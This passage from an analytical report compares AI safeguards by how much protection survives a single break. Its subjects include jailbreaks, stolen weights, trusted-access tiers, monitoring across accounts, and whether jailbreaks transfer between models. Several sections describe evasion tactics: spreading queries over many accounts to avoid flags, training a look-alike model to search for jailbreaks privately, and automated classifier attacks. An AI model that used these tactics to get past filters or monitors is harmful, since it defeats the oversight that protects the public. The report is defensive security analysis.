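| Fable 5 "fix this code" jailbreak | Probably every user of the model | Days at most | Rewording a request | Days | 18 days | Answers already given, and 19 days without the model |
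| Published guard model | Every unmodified copy | Private tests on a downloaded copy | Almost nothing | Long, because the developer sees no inputs | As long as each company takes to update | Harm that got through |
| Stolen weights | The whole model, without its outer safeguards | Unknown for frontier models | About $45 an hour to run a 2-terabyte model | Possibly never | Never | Everything the copy can do |
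| Attestation key | Every verifier that accepts any genuine chip | Under $1,000 of equipment | Almost nothing | Possibly never | Revocation works until the next extraction | Data and weights already sent |

Once somebody has found a break, reusing it always takes little effort. How well the defender can repair the break varies much more.

Breaks were detected quickly mainly when the finder went public or told the company. A break that someone uses secretly may never be detected, so the table probably makes breaks look easier to notice than they are.

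### Why keys split better than models

A stored key is an arbitrary number, so a defender can easily replace one key with a million different ones, none of which reveals anything about the others. One extracted key can still defeat the safeguard everywhere if the keys are derived from a common secret, as in HDCP, or if a verifier accepts any of them, as many verifiers do with attestation keys. The defender can fix both problems by choosing the keys independently and keeping a list of which ones to accept.

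Filters are harder to split into independent versions. The defender can train a second filter, but if it learns from similar examples, the same input may get past both. The only way to know how often this happens is to test both filters on the same inputs.

Splitting hardly works for weights, because each copy is the complete model unless the developer has removed something from it.

### Access tiers

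AI companies can also give different groups of customers different levels of access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, also called Daybreak, gives approved security teams help that its models refuse to give the public. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. For defensive work, Daybreak Blue removes the cyber filters around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, which approved organisations can use to attack systems they have permission to test.

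GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them with Red. Blue makes a bigger difference on simpler requests. OpenAI reports that it raised Sol's completion rate on requests for proof-of-concept exploits from 5% to 90%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4% to 92%.

Someone who steals a Blue account therefore gets past the filters without a jailbreak. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. Individuals who want Blue access must prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough. OpenAI also bans customers from reselling access, and the reduced safeguards apply only once someone turns them on.

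Suppose OpenAI has 5,000 trusted accounts and each has a 0.1% chance per year of being stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%, and the average is five thefts a year. But each thief gets only one account, which OpenAI can close without affecting the other 4,999. In this respect, trusted accounts are much like separate keys.

The tiers do less against jailbreaks. Blue customers and the public use the same model, so a jailbreak that gets past the public filters gives access to many of the abilities that Blue unlocks. GPT-5.6-Cyber has its own weights, but it differs mainly in refusing less often, and most of its skill is probably in the public model too. On the standard version of ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

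OpenAI has made the tiers stricter for its stronger models. By November 2026, Blue customers got reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna but still had the standard safeguards on Astra and both GPT-6.2 models. Reduced refusals on those three required the Red tier, which is generally open only to organisations.

### Accounts that look risky

OpenAI trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal rule that the company can switch on for users it has flagged as high risk. Under this rule, Astra refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for these accounts.

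A jailbreak developed on an ordinary account might fail under the stricter rule, but it might also work, because the rule is part of the same trained model. OpenAI could measure this by trying known jailbreaks under both rules. An attacker could also avoid the stricter rule by opening a new account or testing inputs in private first.

Punishing accounts is more complicated when a customer has customers of its own. Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students who all use OpenAI's model through one account, and one student keeps asking about dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that repeated high-risk requests lead to a warning, and that the whole company then loses access to the model, usually after seven days.

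The company can prevent this by attaching a safety identifier, a scrambled but stable label for each student, to every request. OpenAI can then block one student without blocking the other 49,999. Anthropic could not limit its remedy in this way during the June shutdown of Fable 5.

Safety identifiers are optional, and they stop an attacker only if the tutoring company prevents blocked students from registering again. The developer also has to pass the identifier separately in each of OpenAI's interfaces. Mistaken blocks are hard to correct because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

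Instead of banning an account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, or invite the user to apply for trusted access. These milder options matter because security researchers often look like attackers.

### Patterns across conversations

A filter that reads one message at a time can miss a harmful project that a user has split into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes such steps spread over several conversations, accounts and products. OpenAI already used automated systems with GPT-5.6 to look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

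In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported automated attacks that took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The attacks on OpenAI's classifiers used accounts exempt from bans. The paper advised companies to watch for suspicious patterns across traffic.

Counting the flags on each account can help reveal an attacker, even though a single flag is weak evidence. Suppose a filter flags one in 1,000 requests from ordinary users and one in 100 from an attacker searching for a jailbreak. If the attacker sends 10,000 requests from one account, the company sees about 100 flags instead of the 10 it would expect from an ordinary user, far more than chance could explain.

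If an attacker spreads 10,000 requests over 1,000 accounts, each account sends only ten. If each request has a 1% chance of being flagged, about 90% of the accounts have no flags (0.99^10). The company then has to link the accounts some other way, such as by payment details or similar wording, and has to keep enough data to do so. OpenAI's separate monitor for agents that exceed their instructions can't join some developers' requests into one conversation, because the requests have no lasting identifier.

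This kind of monitoring works best while an attacker is still searching. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum may need only a few requests, which leaves much less of a pattern to find.

### Can a model vary like a key?

A company could also give each customer a slightly different filter, or replace the filter after a leak. Much of the research on this uses image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

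Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, tested switching to a new version of a classifier each time its weights leak, assuming the defender notices every leak. Each version learns from the same real images plus some synthetic ones unrelated to the task. The synthetic images differ between versions, so each version has some weaknesses of its own. The researchers trained 50 versions for each task and selected a sequence of eight. On pictures of animals and vehicles, accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.1% for an ordinary classifier to 91.4%.

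Attack images made with one version fooled another 19% of the time on average for pictures of animals and vehicles, 13% for skin lesions and 2% for faces. But someone with the weights of the first seven versions could fool the eighth 75.2% of the time on the animals and vehicles. A filter designed to recognise attacks based on earlier versions reduced this to 22.5%. The versions are more like HDCP's related keys than independent random keys, where having the first seven would give no help with the eighth.

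*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a seller who gives each customer a different copy of a model. In one example, a driver experiments on his own car until he finds a way to alter a road sign so that the car misreads it, then leaves the sign for other cars. The seller adds a small component to each copy that creates false weak spots to attract an attacker's search. These decoys are in different places in each copy.

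If an input made for one copy works on any other with probability t, it defeats on average this share of n copies:

(1 + (n − 1)t) / n

The table applies this to some of Zhang and colleagues' results.

| How the copies differ | Chance that an attack carries over (t) | Share defeated, 10 copies | Share defeated, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate training, worst result | 27.0% | 34% | 28% |
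| Separate training, road signs | 7.0% | 16% | 8% |
| Decoys, same attack on road signs | 0.5% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Independent keys, for comparison | 0% | 10% | 1% |

The share defeated never falls below t, however many copies the seller makes. The seller therefore soon gains more from making the copies more different than from making more of them.

The best decoys added only 2 kilobytes and 0.4 milliseconds per copy, whereas training a new copy took about an hour. They lowered accuracy on road signs from 95.8% to 95.3%. A different type of decoy worked worse than separate training, and 27.5% of the same attacks carried over. Even with the best type, attackers fooled their own copy 96% of the time, so the decoys limit how far a break spreads but do not prevent it. Their benefit shrank steadily when several customers pooled their copies.

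The two papers differ on how much separate training helps by itself. Ding and colleagues expected models trained on the same data to share most of their weaknesses, but in five of Zhang and colleagues' six tests, only 5% to 8% of attacks carried over. The difference probably comes from the attackers. Ding's had the leaked weights and could change each image by a fixed amount, while Zhang's could only submit images, and at least some of their methods kept shrinking the change until it barely worked. An attack that barely works on one copy can easily fail on the next, so a more determined attacker might do considerably better.

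### Do jailbreaks carry over too?

Language models seem to have the same problem. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak is more likely to carry over to a second model if it works strongly on the first and if the two models represent text in similar ways internally. Both findings suggest that splitting would be less effective, because universal jailbreaks, which a company most wants to contain, tend to be strong, and variants of one model are likely to be more similar than models from different companies.

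An attacker can train his own model to resemble a hosted one. Angell and colleagues trained one model on another's answers to harmless questions and found that jailbreaks developed on the first model then worked better on the second. A company's answers to harmless questions can therefore help an attacker search for jailbreaks in private, even if the company refuses every harmful request.

Even very different models can share a weakness. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which the same jailbreak worked on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and an OPT model with 125 million. The paper also explores whether defenders can use small models to detect prompts that would work on a large one.

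Changing the defence for every request has a different effect. Suppose a jailbreak works on 20% of a filter's variants and the company picks a variant at random for each request. An attacker with one short question needs five attempts on average. An attacker who needs ten steps, and must start again after any failure, succeeds about once in 10 million attempts (0.2^10). If the attacker can repeat a failed step instead, the attack takes only about 50 requests on average. Random variation is therefore most useful when failed attempts lead to bans.

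The best-known defence of this kind, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by how the model responds to most of them. This can disrupt jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of characters, but a few typos barely change a persuasive story. In a comparison of defences for a small Llama model, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reported scores for SmoothLLM from 0.18 to 0.84, depending on the type of jailbreak. The paper's own method scored at least 0.92 on every type.

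*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites each prompt according to a rule before the model reads it. The company could keep the rule secret and change it like a key. But the experiments used only fixed jailbreaks written by attackers who didn't know about the defence, so the results don't show how much protection the secrecy adds. A better test would let attackers who know the method, but not the rule, keep trying until they succeed. The testers would then change the rule and count how many of the successful jailbreaks still work.

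Random keys worked better for text watermarks, where each key produces its own rule for choosing words. Varying a jailbreak defence requires changing what the model recognises as harmful, and nobody knows how to make those changes independent from one variant to the next.

### What splitting costs

If each of 100 compartments has a 1% chance of a break in a year, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. For a single shared safeguard with the same risk, it is 1%.

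Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster who can use only one of the 100 compartments earns less than if he could use them all, but someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen needs only one answer. If he can reach every compartment, dividing the fleet raises his chance of getting that answer from 1% to 63%.

Each compartment also has to be tested. If OpenAI divided the 700,000 GPU hours of its jailbreak search among 100 variants, each would get 7,000 hours. Some of the testing would apply to all the variants, but only where they share weaknesses, and variants that share most of their weaknesses add little protection. The split might therefore raise the risk per compartment above 1%.

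Smaller compartments also each produce less evidence of an attack. Suppose a company normally gets 100 flagged requests a day, and a new jailbreak adds 40. The usual daily variation is about 10, so the company should notice the increase immediately. If the requests are instead split evenly among 100 compartments with separate records, the jailbreak raises each compartment's daily average from 1 to 1.4, which nobody would notice.

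A company can avoid this by splitting the filters but sending all their reports to one team. Every compartment then depends on the reporting system, so an attacker who could disable it would stop the reports from all of them. But he would still have to get past the filters, so this seems a good compromise for a company that runs its own service. Separate companies that download the same guard model usually have no shared team to receive their reports.

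### How much survives a break

The table ranks the main defences by how much protection is left after one break, from most to least.

| Defence | What one break gives the attacker | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use photo keys | One signed picture | Every other key |
| Separate disc-player keys with revocation | Every disc already sold | New discs, after revocation |
| Trusted accounts | One customer's access | Every other account |
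| Training without dangerous knowledge | A stolen model that lacks the knowledge | Most of the protection, until long retraining |
| Account enforcement and monitoring across traffic | An input that the filters miss | Detection of suspicious behaviour |
| Varied copies of a filter | The copies on which the input also works | 72% to 98% of 100 copies in the image tests; unknown for language models |
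| One hosted filter | Every user's requests, until repair | Other layers, then the repaired filter |
| One watermark key | Forgery of any marked text | New text, after rotation |
| One published guard model | Every copy that nobody has updated | Other safeguards that each company runs |
| Secrecy of the weights | The whole model | Nothing outside the model |

The top three safeguards limit a break to something the defender can identify and cancel, such as a picture, a player or an account. Filtered training data ranks high because it is one of the few protections that still work after someone steals the model's weights. It would rank lower for keeping hacking skills out of a model, because they are harder to filter out.

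The order in the middle is less certain. Account enforcement would drop several places if it relied on the same monitors the jailbreak had bypassed. A hosted filter would move up if the company had a weaker model to fall back on during the repair.

Experts would also disagree about the order because they worry about different harms. Someone concerned mainly with biological weapons might rank one well-tested filter above 100 varied ones, since a single failure could be enough for an attack. Someone concerned with fraud would probably rank the varied filters higher.

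Trusted accounts contain a break well, but they remain contentious because many defenders won't qualify, an objection Moussouris raised to Anthropic's version. No single company's defences can stop attackers from moving to a less protected model.

The most important technical disagreement is whether repairs can block whole families of jailbreaks, as OpenAI's results for Astra suggest, or whether similar ones will keep appearing, as AISI expected for GPT-5.6. To find out, the same testers could attack a model after each repair and record how long they take to find the next universal jailbreak. If the time grows from hours to months, hosted filters should rank much higher.
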